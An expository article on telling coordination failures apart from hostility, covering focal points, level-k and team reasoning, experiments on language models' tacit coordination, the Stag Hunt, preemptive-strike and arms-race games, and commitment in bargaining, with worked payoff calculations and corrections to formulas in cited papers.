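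One way to distinguish incompatible conventions from hostility is to introduce an agent that plays exactly like a member of the group but that the group believes is an outsider. The group should do well with this agent if only the conventions were at fault, whereas a hostile group would still try to make it fail. The test can mislead if members expect outsiders to choose a different lever and switch to that one to help, so the experimenter should also tell them which lever the newcomer will choose.

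Repeating the interaction is only of limited help in telling incompatible conventions from deliberate conflict. Cooperative agents that can learn should start to adopt a shared convention, while hostile ones should keep failing to coordinate. But many trained agents can't change their behaviour during a test, so they will keep failing even if they are cooperative.

The experimenter can separate habit from hostility by having the outsider announce in advance that it will choose the group's usual lever, and then choose it. A friendly agent will choose the same lever, and so will one that can only repeat its habit. A hostile agent will switch to a different lever if it values each point the outsider loses more than a point of its own. If it values the outsider's loss less than that, it will still match, and the test won't reveal its hostility.

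## Focal points in coordination without communication

Agents usually learn a convention from earlier meetings or shared training. Without either, and with no chance to talk, they can still choose the same option if it stands out to all of them. Economists call such an option a focal point, following Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of Schelling's examples, two people each name heads or tails and win a prize only if they name the same side. Most people choose heads, although matching on tails would win the same prize.

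Standard game theory can't explain this success because it ignores what the options are called. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that two agents who ignore the names, and have no other way to tell the options apart, can only choose at random. With *n* options, they match with probability 1/*n*. If they each had to name a number from 1 to 100, they would match 1% of the time. People do better because many of them choose numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

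Coordination can fail because no option stands out, or because different options stand out to different agents. In both cases, all the agents may have wanted to choose the same option.

### How salience guides a choice

In level-k reasoning, one of the two main accounts of how people use salience, each agent imagines a partner who thinks one step less than it does. A level-0 agent chooses whatever appeals to it. A level-1 agent expects a level-0 partner and chooses what will probably appeal to that partner, a level-2 agent expects a level-1 partner, and so on.

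Two people can coordinate without communicating even if their shared taste is weak. Suppose that 30% of people would pick Florida from a list of five places, and 17.5% would pick each of the others. Two people who follow their own taste match only about 21% of the time. But Florida is still the best guess about what the other person would pick, so if both choose by making that guess, they always match.

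In team reasoning, each agent asks which rule would work best for the pair if both followed it. For example, two agents may need to pick the same item, without communicating, from a list of four US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The rule "choose the odd one out" leads both to Ontario, even if neither likes Ontario.

Team reasoning and level-k reasoning can predict different choices in the lever game, where two players score only if they choose the same lever. Each of nine levers is worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Team reasoners choose the tenth because it is the only one they can both identify. If level-0 agents are attracted by the payoffs, they choose one of the other nine, so agents at level 1 and above have no reason to choose the tenth.

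Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested people on games with a similar structure. Two of the three possible matches were interchangeable, and the third was the best choice for a team. People were more likely to reason as a team when the third match gave the players more equal payoffs than the others did, and less likely to when both players would have earned more from either of the others, as in the lever game. People seem to use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the payoffs.

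### Separating what people like from how they match

Two people who choose the same thing may simply have the same taste. To account for this, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who were rewarded for matching. As Ballestero and colleagues summarise this work, an option has primary salience if people tend to choose it without any reason to match, and secondary salience if they choose it because they expect it to be salient to others. With what Mehta and colleagues called Schelling salience, people look for a rule that singles out one option, such as the Eiffel Tower as a meeting place in Paris. Secondary salience fits level-k reasoning, while Schelling salience is closer to team reasoning.

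Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden made the comparison finer in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They gave people lists of options under three instructions:

- "Pick" asked them to choose an option, with no partner to consider.
- "Guess" asked them to guess what another person would choose.
- "Coordinate" asked them to choose the same option as a partner who was also trying to match.

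If people coordinate by predicting each other's tastes, the answers they give when trying to coordinate should resemble their guesses about what others would pick. If they instead look for a rule that singles out one option, they may coordinate on something that few people picked for themselves or guessed others would pick.

To compare the conditions, researchers use the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If *n* is the number of players and *m*ⱼ is the number who chose option *j*, then the index is

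Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where the sum runs over the options. Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 between three options. The index is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4.

Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised index, which is 1.2 in this example. The index averages about 1 when players choose at random and equals the number of options when they all agree. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with the sum running up to *n*, the number of players, but it should run up to the number of options, as it does in the paper's appendix.

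The normalised index for people in Amsterdam was 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. In Nottingham it was 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. People in Nottingham matched only slightly better when coordinating than when guessing, which fits level-k reasoning. In Amsterdam, most of the improvement came from the instruction to coordinate, which fits team reasoning better.

The kinds of options people chose support this reading of the Amsterdam results. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the options by what might make them stand out. In Amsterdam, people asked to pick or guess leaned towards extremes, such as the largest or smallest item. When asked to coordinate, they shifted towards the only item that lacked some property the others shared. This evidence is only suggestive because it depends on a language model's classifications.

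### Where language models match people and where they trail

Aharon and colleagues gave the same 28 questions, 14 from each city, to more than 20 language models. They asked each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI.

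The pooled answers of all seven models matched one another more often than people's answers did when the task was only to pick. This lead narrowed when the task was to guess or coordinate. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

The models did better when Aharon and colleagues looked at one family at a time. The table shows the normalised index averaged over the questions.

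| Group and questions | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama, Amsterdam | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen, Amsterdam | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama, Nottingham | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen, Nottingham | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Much of the models' success seems to come from their similarity to each other. Compared with picking, the instruction to coordinate raised people's index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but it raised no model family's index by more than 0.29. An advantage that depends on similarity may disappear with a different partner, as it often does in cross-play between separately trained agents.

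On some questions, the models chose different focal points from people. Asked to choose between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of prizes, people chose "win money", but the models most often chose "win chocolate". Given the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

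Raising the GPT-oss models' reasoning effort from low to medium or high didn't reliably raise the index and sometimes lowered it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. That rule works if both partners see the options in the same order, but Aharon and colleagues had shuffled them.

Longer reasoning can also turn up more ways for an option to stand out. Given the same list of years and told to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B on high effort often chose 1978, when Nottingham Forest won the football league. This is a good reason, but it only helps if the partner thinks of it too, and reasoning longer about the options doesn't necessarily reveal which feature the partner will use.

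A prompt about culture worked better. It told the model that it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam, depending on the question set, and that its partner was a human from the same city. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or exceeded people's scores in both cities. On the question about days and times, nearly all their answers were Saturday night, and the coordination index was 4.74 out of 5.

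The prompt changed two things at once, since the original had said that the partner was another language model. The improvement might therefore come from thinking about a human partner or from thinking about the city. In an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, telling models that they faced "another person" rather than an identical copy made little difference to the results on average, which makes the human-partner explanation less likely. But that experiment used different questions, so a direct test would change only the partner in the Nottingham prompt.

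The culture prompt also failed on some questions. Given a list of Ontario, Florida and three other US states, people trying to match favoured Florida, but the models kept choosing whichever option came first. When a different prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, nearly all the models switched to Ontario. Their coordination index rose to 2.86, close to people's 2.88. But a model that chose Ontario would still fail to match a person who chose Florida.

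Two groups can therefore have similar scores but fail completely to coordinate with each other, and pooling them may not reveal the failure. Suppose ten people all choose Florida and ten models all choose Ontario. No person matches any model, but the index for all twenty is (10×9 + 10×9) / (20×19), or about 0.47. Normalised for five options, this is about 2.4, well above chance. To detect the failure, an experimenter has to count the pairs of one person and one model separately.

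Aharon and colleagues measured the effect of adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to people's, but they used the pooled index. On the Nottingham questions, adding the model's answers lowered the index for coordinating by 0.87 with the original prompt and 0.49 with the culture prompt. On the Amsterdam questions, the corresponding drops were 0.54 and 0.09. The culture prompt evidently made the model's choices more like people's. The losses for mixed pairs were probably larger than these figures.

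### When agents need to choose differently

Sometimes agents do better by choosing differently, such as when two delivery robots should take separate routes. When there are many options, agents can usually do this by choosing at random. For example, two agents who each pick a random letter of the alphabet will pick different letters 25 times out of 26 on average.

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether language models can coordinate both to give matching answers and to give different ones. They gave people and 16 models open questions, such as naming a city or a letter. In one condition the subjects only had to give a valid answer, in another they earned a reward for matching, and in a third they earned it for differing.

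When matching answers were rewarded, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When different answers were rewarded, copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Both groups changed their answers to suit the incentive, but the models were much worse at giving different answers. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

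Ballestero and colleagues call a baseline tendency to act alike "primary algorithmic monoculture", and changes in similarity made in response to incentives "strategic algorithmic monoculture". All 16 models they tested agreed with copies of themselves more often than people agreed with each other, even when there was no incentive to match. This tendency makes it easier for models to match, but harder for them to differ when they should.

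In their written reasoning, the models often recognized that they should give an obscure answer, but two copies that reason alike can arrive at the same one. Telling them to list many valid answers and then choose one at random helped them give different answers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped, but it made them worse at matching. Even at extreme temperature settings, they remained worse than people at differing and better at matching.

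This kind of failure can easily look like competition. If two scheduling agents keep booking the same meeting room, an observer may conclude that both want it, when each may be trying to pick a room the other won't. Telling one agent which room the other has chosen also helps distinguish the two cases, because an agent that was trying to avoid a clash will switch.

### When the options pay unequally

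So far the agents have had no reason to prefer one match to another. Schelling thought focal points could also settle mild disagreements, because a pair that needs to agree has to accept whatever signal it can find.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that a focal point can fail when players disagree even slightly about which outcome is better. In one of their games, two people imagined choosing between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street, and would get nothing unless they chose the same building. In the equal version, each would get $100 if their choices matched. In an unequal version, Player 1 would get $110 and Player 2 would get $100 if both chose the AT&T Building, and these amounts would be swapped if both chose the Sears Tower.

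People usually matched when the payoffs were equal and one label stood out, but the labels lost much of their effect when the payoffs differed slightly. In some two-option games with a payoff difference of only 2%, people matched less often than they would have by choosing at random. The skyscraper game was hypothetical, but Crawford and colleagues also ran games for real payments of $5 and $6.

They suggested level-k reasoning as an explanation. Suppose a level-0 player usually goes to the building that pays it more. A level-1 Player 1 expects Player 2 to go to the Sears Tower and goes there too, giving up the extra $10. This is the better choice if Player 1 thinks Player 2 is more than 52.4% (110/210) likely to go there. A level-1 Player 2 also gives way and goes to the AT&T Building, so two level-1 players miss each other. Two level-2 players also miss each other, because each expects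 the other to give way and goes to the building that pays it more. A level-1 player and a level-2 player match.

No player in either failure wants to end up with nothing. The level-2 players each insist on the larger share only because they have misjudged each other. Their failure looks like a clash of interests, and their interests do differ by $10, but each stands to lose $100 if they fail to match. Even a small difference in interests can cause a breakdown by changing what each player expects.

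A game called the Bargaining Table increases the conflict of interest. Two players, Blue and Yellow, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board that also contains disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to Blue or Yellow. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose 20% of its value.

In one game, two disks worth 3 each lie nearer to Blue's square, and disks worth 3, 1 and 2 lie nearer to Yellow's. The players get 6 each if both use distance as a focal point and claim only the disks nearer to their own squares, but they lose 2.4 each if both claim everything.

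Each player has 2ᵏ ways to assign *k* disks, so there are 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 4ᵏ joint choices. Aharon and colleagues give 2ᵏ⁺¹, which is correct only for a single disk. The game with five disks has 1,024 joint choices rather than 64. Only 32 are equilibria, because either player can avoid the penalty on a disputed disk by giving way.

Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss-120B play ten of these games against choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. Playing as Blue, it scored 29.1 in total, and the students playing Yellow scored 31.7. When students played both sides, they scored 23.8 as Blue and 27.6 as Yellow. The model behaved much like a simple program that gives every disk to the nearer player. As on the matching questions, more reasoning didn't improve its results.

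A program that always claimed every disk did even better for itself, scoring 37.5 as Blue while the students lost 11.1. Two such programs playing each other would lose 20.8 each. So a player can gain by claiming every disk when the other player gives way, and a low joint score in this game may come from one player deliberately exploiting the other.

How the players assigned a disputed disk can help explain why they failed to coordinate. If both claimed it, they may both be greedy, or they may disagree about which of them it is closer to. If each gave it to the other, greed can't be the explanation, and they probably misjudged each other.

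### Signs of a failure of salience

When salience fails, agents either scatter their choices across the options or split into groups that each favour a different option. If choices are scattered, the normalised index stays near 1 even when the agents are trying to coordinate. If the agents split into groups, they match well within each group but seldom between groups. Both failures persist when every option has the same payoff and respond to changes in the labels, which shows that salience is the problem.

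An experimenter can therefore change the labels and the payoffs separately. Renaming the options so that one stands out doesn't change the payoffs, and *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* points out that people are unlikely to choose a label just because they like it. Making the payoffs equal while keeping the labels removes the reason to insist on a particular option.

| Test | Failure of salience | Clash of interests |
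|---|---|---|
| Make one option stand out | Matching improves a lot | Matching improves less |
| Make the payoffs equal | The failure continues | Matching improves, if some option stands out |
| Compare each choice with the agent's own favourite | No consistent lean | Agents lean towards their own favourites, or away from them to accommodate the other |

Agents may lean towards their own favourites without choosing to fail. To check, the experimenter can add the "guess" task and ask each player which building the other will choose. If Player 1 went to the AT&T Building expecting to meet Player 2 there, the failure was miscoordination, even though Player 1 wanted the extra $10. If Player 1 correctly predicted that Player 2 would be at the Sears Tower and still stayed away, neither salience nor the $10 explains the choice, because going to the Sears Tower would have paid $100 instead of nothing.

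## Mistrust and the choice of a safe but worse outcome

Both hunters in the Stag Hunt can see that hunting stag together is best, so they don't need a focal point. But each needs enough confidence that the other will hunt stag too.

With the payoffs used earlier, hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that a hunter gives to the other hunting stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 3/4. If each hunter thinks the other will probably hunt stag, but is only 70% sure, both will hunt hare.

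*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, introduced two terms for comparing such equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent gets more from it, so joint stag payoff-dominates joint hare. Risk dominance accounts for the danger of misjudging the other agent. In a symmetric game with two agents and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both choose the option that pays more on average against a partner equally likely to choose either. Stag pays 2 on average against such a partner and hare pays 3, so joint hare is risk-dominant. If hare paid 1, a hunter would do better with stag whenever the partner was more than 25% likely to choose it, and joint stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

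### How doubt grows with the size of the group

A well-known experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, extends the Stag Hunt to more players and more options. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, and the lowest effort in the group limits what everyone can earn. In dollars, a player's payoff for a round is

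0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Everyone earns $1.30 if all players choose an effort of 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes groups of 14 to 16 students whose choices were widely scattered at first and then fell towards the lowest effort. Within ten rounds, 72% of the players had reached effort 1. Among players who kept the same partner, effort rose instead, and 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds. Players who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

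Group size matters because one doubtful player can lower the payoff for everyone. Suppose the players consider only efforts 7 and 1. Choosing 7 is then better only if there is a more than 50% chance that everyone else does too. A player in a pair therefore needs to be more than 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the others, if they choose independently. Players in fixed pairs could also hope that choosing 7 would lead their partner to choose a higher effort in later rounds.

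The slide could also have meant that the students didn't understand the game. Van Huyck and colleagues checked this with a version in which effort cost nothing and choosing 7 was never a mistake. There, 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% of the players fell to effort 1 within five rounds. They knew which outcome was best, because they had just reached it, but they didn't trust each other to keep choosing 7 once a high choice was risky.

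### Attacking out of fear

The players in these games protect themselves by withdrawing. If an agent can instead disable the other by moving first, mistrust may lead it to attack. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recount Schelling's example of an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each is tempted to shoot before being shot and knows that the other is tempted too.

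Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack, even between rational players. To see how they might, suppose everyone in a population believes that 10% of people attack for no reason. Another 15% are nervous enough to strike first when the chance of being attacked is 10%, which raises the chance to 25%. At 25%, another 20% strike, raising it to 45%, and everyone else strikes when the chance is above 40%. Everyone ends up attacking, even if the 10% don't exist, as long as everyone believes in them. But if only 10% of people were in the first nervous group, the chance would stop at 20%, too low to provoke the next group, and most people would stay peaceful.

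A first strike protects the attacker only if it leaves the other side unable to hit back. Abbink and colleagues explain that this is why submarines carrying nuclear missiles helped keep the peace during the Cold War. Neither superpower could find and destroy all of the other's submarines, so striking first offered no safety.

### Fear and ambition behind the same weapons

A frightened state may also buy weapons, and these may frighten its neighbours. The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of rivalry between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. One arms out of fear, the other sees a threat and arms in response, and both become less secure. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness. Reassurance can calm a spiral but may encourage an expansionist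 state. Threats can restrain that kind of state, but they can also make a frightened one more dangerous.

The same build-up fits both models. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is ambitious, and that an ambitious rival would arm with probability 90% and a peaceful but frightened one with probability 80%. Seeing the rival arm should raise the observer's estimate only to about 22%. But an observer who is sure of its own good intentions may not see why the rival would be afraid. If it thinks a peaceful rival would arm with probability only 20%, the same evidence raises its estimate to about 53%. Jervis thought that states often make this mistake because they underestimate how threatening their own weapons look.

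*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes mistrust from two other ways such a rivalry can go wrong. Mistrust is uncertainty about the other side itself, such as whether Athens wanted to dominate Sparta's region. A misperception is a wrong impression of what the other side did, for example when a junior commander acts more aggressively than the leaders wanted. A misunderstanding concerns what the other side has seen or how far it trusts you. For example, Athens might think that building more ships merely preserves the status quo and assume that Sparta agrees, when Sparta sees aggression. Athens could correct this by learning how Sparta saw the ships, but Sparta still wouldn't know what Athens wanted.

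Convincing evidence of peaceful intentions can be hard to provide. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online essay, quotes Schelling on a paradox that the physicist Leo Szilard pointed out. A country that isn't planning a surprise attack might want to give foreign spies immunity, because the enemy may trust only its own spies to report that no attack is planned.

### Taking away the other player's button

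Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game to find out whether people attack from fear or from spite. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen, and either could press a button within a short time. The first to press paid 100 yen, cost the other 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

A player could therefore benefit from pressing only as a defence. Let *r* be the probability that the other player presses, and suppose that each is equally likely to be faster if both do. The expected payoff is 1,500 − 1,000*r* from waiting and 1,400 − 450*r* from pressing, so pressing is better when *r* is above 2/11, or about 18%. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that the game resembles a Stag Hunt, since it has one equilibrium in which both players wait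 and another in which both press. With these payoffs, the first is payoff-dominant and the second is risk-dominant.

About half of the players pressed the button. In another condition, Simunovic and colleagues gave only one player a working button. That player could do the same damage at the same price but had no attack to fear, and only 1 in 26 pressed. A purely spiteful player should have been at least as willing to press in this condition, because the attack was certain to succeed, so the large drop is good evidence that fear caused most of the attacks.

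The experiment doesn't rule out spite altogether. With only 26 players, the true attack rate in the one-sided version could be nearly 20%. Some people may also be willing to hurt an armed opponent but ashamed to hurt a helpless one, so removing the opponent's button might reduce some of the spite as well as the fear.

The same researchers asked players about their motives in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), where each player started with 1,000 yen and an attack cost the victim 500. This time 34 of 176 players pressed. They rated their worry that the other player would press first at 5.47 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.72 for those who didn't press. They answered after the game, so some may have been justifying themselves. Half of the 34 said they would be more satisfied if both had waited than if their attack had succeeded. Another 12 were indifferent,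 and only five preferred the successful attack. Spite is a natural explanation for those five, and the indifferent players are hard to classify.

Players in the 2017 experiment may have attacked less because a smaller share of their money was at risk. A victim lost 50% of it, compared with 80% in the experiment by Mifune and colleagues, where players started with 500 yen and a victim lost 400. The threshold at which pressing becomes worthwhile doesn't seem to explain the lower attack rate. In the 2017 experiment, *r* had to be above a third. In the experiment by Mifune and colleagues it had to be above 40%, yet about 40% of individuals attacked each other.

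Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play against single opponents. They expected people to fear a group more than an individual, but individuals attacked groups no more often than they attacked other individuals. Groups attacked single opponents about twice as often as individuals did, perhaps because they expected a lone player to panic and strike first. If so, they overestimated the danger, since the lone players mostly didn't attack.

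### Strikes over many rounds

Fear has a similar effect when players have time to build a relationship. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studies a first-strike game in which two players earn money over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other at any point. The victim loses all earnings so far and most future income, and can no longer strike. The attacker gains no money. Up to 80% of players struck. Abbink and de Haan compared four conditions and found a strong fear of pure nastiness, but no pure nastiness itself. They also found that mutual trust could make players much less hostile.

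Abbink and colleagues later added an arms race. Over 12 rounds, players could buy one "rocket" per round for 1 Australian dollar, and they could strike for $1.50 in any of those rounds or a thirteenth. A player with more rockets could disable the other safely, but if both had the same number, a strike disabled both.

| Condition | Pairs in which a strike occurred |
|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
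| Players can't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, with a chance to trade each round | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's rockets, only those who were ahead struck, and nine did so as soon as they gained the lead. They had reason to fear what would happen if the other player caught up, a motive close to the one behind preventive war. An observer might conclude from the timing that they had been waiting for a chance to dominate, but they took nothing from their victims. Fear may not have been the only motive, since striking also saved them the cost of buying more rockets.

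The timing of a strike helps separate fear from spite. Three of these players struck in the last round, when an opponent with fewer rockets could no longer hurt them. Fear can't explain those strikes, but spite might. In the condition with hidden rockets, the player who made one of the three strikes said it was an accident.

### Why a language model might hunt hare

The Stag Hunt is now a common test for language models, but a model that chooses hare doesn't necessarily distrust its partner. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) warns that theories about beliefs in this game don't show that language-model agents form beliefs in the same way. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulates pairs of learning agents. Most pairings settled on stag, but pairs of its "AI" agents did not. A simple learner can abandon stag because stag gave low payoffs in early trials, without having any view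 of its partner.

Risk aversion can also look like mistrust. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds "You are risk averse" to a model's instructions to make it more cautious, and scores the model by how often it chooses hare rather than stag. Suppose a cautious hunter values points by their square root. Stag is then worth 2*p* and hare about 1.73, so the hunter needs to be about 87% sure of its partner instead of 75%. If it is 80% sure, it hunts hare, while a bolder hunter who is only 76% sure hunts stag, so the score would make the more trusting hunter look less trusting.

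Changing the payoffs in a Stag Hunt can give a rough measure of an agent's confidence that its partner will hunt stag. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a standard version, in which hunting stag is worthwhile above 2/3 confidence, and a riskier one, in which the threshold is 3/4. A model that hunts stag in the first and hare in the second behaves as if its confidence is between 2/3 and 3/4, assuming it is risk-neutral.

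In a larger group, choosing hare is even weaker evidence of distrust. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), hare yields 12, while stag yields 20 only if all ten agents choose it. An agent that expects the others to choose independently must be about 94% sure that each will choose stag before stag is the better choice. An agent that is 90% sure of each one would still do better with hare.

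### Guaranteeing the partner's choice

If mistrust is the cause, cooperation should return when an experimenter guarantees that the partner will cooperate. The disabled button in the preemptive-strike game provides this kind of guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guarantee doesn't change the choice of an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

A hostile hunter may also refuse to hunt stag. By switching to hare, it loses 1 point and makes its partner lose 4, so it will switch if it values each point its partner loses at more than a quarter of a point of its own. A hunter that misread the payoffs may also switch, and the experimenter can check for this by first asking it how many points each outcome gives.

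The agent has to believe the guarantee, and a visible, irreversible choice by the partner is easier to believe than a promise to hunt stag. A believable guarantee removes all risk, so it will persuade a trusting but cautious agent as well as a mistrustful one. To tell these two apart, the experimenter can replace the partner with a random device that hunts stag with a known probability, such as 90%. An agent that accepts this gamble but refuses to hunt stag with a real partner for the same payoffs probably mistrusts the partner.

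## Incompatible demands in bargaining

In the Stag Hunt, both hunters prefer the same outcome, so they need only confidence in each other to reach it. Two bargainers who want different deals can fail to agree even when each is certain that the other wants a deal.

### The demand game

The negotiators who each demanded 60 of 100 were playing a game that John Nash described in 1953. Each player makes a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands total 100 or less, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

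Any two demands that total exactly 100 are an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would receive less. The rules therefore give no reason to choose 50–50 over 60–40 or 90–10, and a player's best demand depends on what the other will ask for.

Suppose each player believes that the other will ask for 40 with probability 0.9 and for 50 otherwise. A player who asks for 50 then expects to get 50 for certain, while one who asks for 60 expects to get 0.9 × 60 = 54 on average. Both players therefore ask for 60 and get nothing. Asking for 60 is the better choice only if the probability that the other player asks for 40 is above 5/6, or about 83%. If both players had put that probability at 0.8, each would have asked for 50 and got it.

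The two demands of 60 came from mistaken beliefs. Each player expected a timid partner and ignored the chance of meeting someone who reasoned the same way. Greed doesn't explain the failure, because the players who would have split the money equally are just as greedy. Either player would have asked for 40 if they had known that the other would ask for 60, so neither chose the breakdown.

### Demands that nobody can withdraw

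Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why bargainers might deliberately give up the freedom to lower a demand when they meet resistance. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

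The tactic backfires if the seller has meanwhile made a binding promise to accept no less than $19,000. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where each offer becomes final once it is signed. If each signs before receiving the other's letter, no sale is possible, even though many prices would have suited both. Public statements can also bind a negotiator. A union leader who stirs up the members over a wage claim may lose the power to accept less, and so may a government that rouses public opinion before a negotiation.

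Economists later asked whether rational bargainers would take this risk. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, each bargainer can back down from a commitment, but only that bargainer knows how much they would lose by doing so. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), deadlock is possible in every equilibrium of this model when a large loss is unlikely. This is because a bargainer has more reason to make a bold demand if the other side would probably lose little by backing down.

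In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, bargainers can either wait or attempt a commitment, which may fail. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), both attempt to commit to taking everything. A simplified version shows why. Suppose two bargainers are dividing 100, and each attempt succeeds 70% of the time. If only one bargainer is committed, that bargainer takes all 100. If both are committed, they get nothing, and if neither is, they split the money equally. The table gives the average payoffs, with the row bargainer's first.

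| | Other waits | Other attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50, 50 | 15, 85 |
| Attempt to commit | 85, 15 | 25.5, 25.5 |

Trying to commit is better for each bargainer whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both try, and the negotiation breaks down whenever both succeed, which happens 49% of the time. Neither has misjudged the other, so better predictions wouldn't help them. They would need a way to promise each other not to try to commit. An observer who saw only two incompatible demands couldn't tell this case from the one in which both bargainers expected a timid partner.

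People don't always use commitments so aggressively. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students bargain over €12 for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. One student proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some sessions, responders could first commit to a minimum share. In others, both students could commit at the same time.

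A self-interested responder should have claimed €10, leaving the proposer no better off than with no deal. Responders instead committed to about €6.45 on average, and their most common choice was an equal split. In late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal when commitments were possible, while rejected offers remained a problem in sessions without commitments.

The students could commit safely because most of them had the same division in mind, €6 each. But a split of €7 for the proposer and €5 for the responder was also defensible, because the proposer was sure of €2 even without an agreement and this split shares the other €10 equally. If proposers had committed to €7 and responders to €6, every negotiation would have failed even though both sides asked only for what they considered fair.

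### Disagreement over what is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when separately trained AI agents follow different principles of fairness. Among games with several equilibria on the Pareto frontier, the paper distinguishes pure coordination problems, such as choosing a side of the road, from bargaining problems, in which the agents prefer different equilibria. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is usually easier than a bargaining problem because it has one obvious way to cooperate.

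Some bargaining problems are symmetric, meaning that for every outcome there is another with the two agents' payoffs swapped. Tossing a coin is then an obvious solution, because it treats both agents alike without wasting anything. Asymmetric problems are harder, such as this version of Battle of the Sexes, in which two agents get nothing if they go to different concerts.

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
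|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow a coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome for the whole group. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs and ranks Bach highest. The egalitarian function uses only the worse-off agent's payoff and ranks Stravinsky highest. Nash proposed multiplying the agents' gains, which ranks the coin toss highest. All three are impartial, since swapping the agents' names wouldn't change any score. Impartiality still rules out some demands. If the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second agent might want the latter, but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher.

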